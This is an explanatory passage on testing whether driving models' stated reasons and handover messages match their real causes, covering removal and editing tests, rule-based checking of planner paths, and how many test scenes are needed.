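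Some of the tests may be too harsh, however. Manalu and colleagues note that neither failing to mention an influence nor succeeding on a single measure settles whether a model's reasoning is faithful. A short explanation has to leave something out, so a driver who braked for a cyclist might not mention the wet road. Foutter and colleagues also describe attempts to train language models to be more faithful, by rewarding reasoning that affects the answer or by teaching the model to prefer faithful examples over unfaithful ones.

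A model's stated confidence is easier to test than its stated reason, because engineers can compare the confidence with how often the model is right. Suppose a car reports 90% confidence in the position of the left lane line on 1,000 occasions and is right on 700 of them. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high, and the engineers can correct for that. But even an accurate confidence figure would be the wrong reason to give for a handover if a different score had triggered the request.

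### Checking the reason from outside

If a model's own account is unreliable, engineers can build the link between reason and action themselves. Jain and colleagues did this with Drive-JEPA, a driving planner they left unchanged. The planner proposes 32 paths and picks the one it rates highest. A separate vision-language model writes a fact sheet listing details such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance the car can travel before it must stop.

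A rule-based program then removes any path that contradicts the fact sheet. A path fails if it does any of these things:

- goes more than half a metre beyond the stated width of the road
- comes within half a metre of another road user
- enters an oncoming lane
- crosses the stop line at a red light
- goes more than 3 metres past the stated free distance

The planner chooses the highest-ranked path that the rules have not excluded. Whenever an exclusion changes the car's path, the program can identify the rule and the fact responsible, so the stated reason is the real one by design.

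Even when the program accurately reports why it rejected a path, that reason is often wrong about the road. On a difficult set of test scenes, the check changed 1,221 frames, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. That left more than 700 frames in which the program reported its reason accurately but the simulator did not support it. On real images, the vision-language model also missed about a third of red lights. If a fact is missing from the sheet, it can't rule out a path, so an investigator will find nothing in the record to question.

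The check raised the planner's driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. With facts taken from the wrong scene, the score was 3.5 points lower. Jain and colleagues also ran a stricter control that switched the planner to its next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The score with the real facts was 2.0 points higher than with this control, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2. Much of the gain may therefore have come from abandoning a bad first choice, whatever the reason. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6, which excludes zero.

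They also fed the facts to a trained network that ranked the paths. When they removed the facts, its choice changed in more than a third of frames, so the facts clearly influenced it. That test doesn't show whether a network uses its input well, and this one used the facts badly. The paths it chose agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time, and it scored no better with the facts than without them.

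Engineers can also train a network to link its stated reasons to its decisions, as Gao and colleagues tried to do with reasons from rule-based planners, but the trained network would still have to pass the editing and removal tests. A program that rejects paths for the reasons it states doesn't need those tests. Engineers still need to check its facts, which they can do one at a time against a map or a simulator.

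The best answer to the view that driving models can't explain themselves is to have a separate program use or check the reason a model gives. Sceptics have good evidence against accepting a model's text on trust. Consistent text can have no influence on the path, influential text can describe things that don't exist, and small changes to an image can alter the action without altering the explanation. These findings count much less against a reason that a separate program has used or checked.

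### Testing the reason for a handover

The removal test is the easiest to apply to a handover, but it can mislead. In the foggy motorway example, the car requests a takeover when its uncertainty score passes 0.50. The score was 0.10 with neither fog nor glare, 0.20 with fog alone, 0.45 with glare alone and 0.65 with both.

Suppose the message is "Fog ahead". When engineers remove the fog from the images, the score falls to 0.45 and the request disappears, so the message passes the removal test. "Low sun" would also pass, since the score without glare is 0.20. The test shows that the car would not have handed over without the fog, but not that fog was the main cause. By the Shapley calculation, glare contributed 0.40 to the score and fog contributed 0.15.

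The result also depends on the threshold, even though the scores stay the same:

| Threshold | Without fog (score 0.45) | Without glare (score 0.20) | Single causes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No request | No request | Fog and glare |
| 0.40 | Request | No request | Glare |
| 0.15 | Request | Request | Neither |

With a threshold of 0.15, fog or glare alone would be enough to trigger the handover request. If engineers remove only one, the other still triggers it, so testing them one at a time would reject both reasons. To find out that the two conditions explain the handover, they have to remove both, which lowers the score to 0.10.

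Testers should also run the test in the other direction, starting with a clear road and adding only the conditions named in the message. At the original threshold of 0.50, neither fog nor glare from low sun triggers a request alone, but the two together do. "Low sun and fog" is therefore the only one of the three messages that passes the test in both directions.

Repeating the test shows which cause matters more. Suppose the score varies between images along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without fog, the average score is 0.45, one standard deviation below the threshold, so about 16% of images would still set off a request. Without glare, the average is six standard deviations below the threshold, and almost none would. "Fog" would therefore pass the test in 84% of trials and "low sun" in nearly all of them.

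Engineers need edited or simulated images for these tests, as they do for the Shapley calculation. Fog is harder to remove than a truck because it covers the whole picture, and the software has to generate whatever the fog hid. Engineers could also compare real drives along the same road on foggy and clear evenings, though the traffic would differ. Whichever method they use, they need a control, such as erasing a roadside sign. If erasing the sign changes the score by 0.15, they can't conclude anything from a 0.20 change after removing the fog.

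These experiments test whether a named cause can explain the request. They don't test whether the car's message would change if the cause changed, because a car that makes no request displays no message. To test that, engineers need scenes that lead to a handover for a different reason. They could keep a thin, harmless fog in every simulated scene and add a different cause of handover to each, such as mud on the camera, missing lane markings or low sun. The simulated drives in which Matsuo and colleagues combined harmless fog with a sharp curve would serve the same purpose. A system that displays "Fog ahead" whenever it detects fog would fail this test.

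Testing whether a system names the planted cause takes many scenes. If it does so in all n scenes, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect result in 60 scenes rules out only error rates above 5%, and engineers would need about 300 scenes to rule out rates above 1%. These bounds apply only to the kinds of cause the engineers thought to plant.

Editing the stated reason is a useful test only if the model writes it before deciding whether to hand over control. If a model first writes "Fog has hidden the lane markings", engineers can replace the sentence with "Lane markings clear" and see whether the handover request disappears. If an uncertainty score triggers the request before the model writes anything, changing the sentence can't affect the request, so the test can't show whether the message is true.

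The separate score may be the better design for handovers. If a false statement that the road is clear can make Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian, a similar statement could stop a car from requesting a takeover when it needs one. A score computed without the text avoids that danger. But the text then has no influence on the decision, so engineers have to test the message against planted causes before drivers see it.

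How strict the test should be depends on who will use the reason. The basic removal test may be enough for a message that only has to help the driver through the next few seconds. A message meant to teach drivers the system's limits should also name the cause that passes most often in repeated trials. Engineers and crash investigators need to repeat the experiment themselves, which they can't do from an entry such as "unplanned event". They need the camera images, the exact software version and any random numbers the software used.
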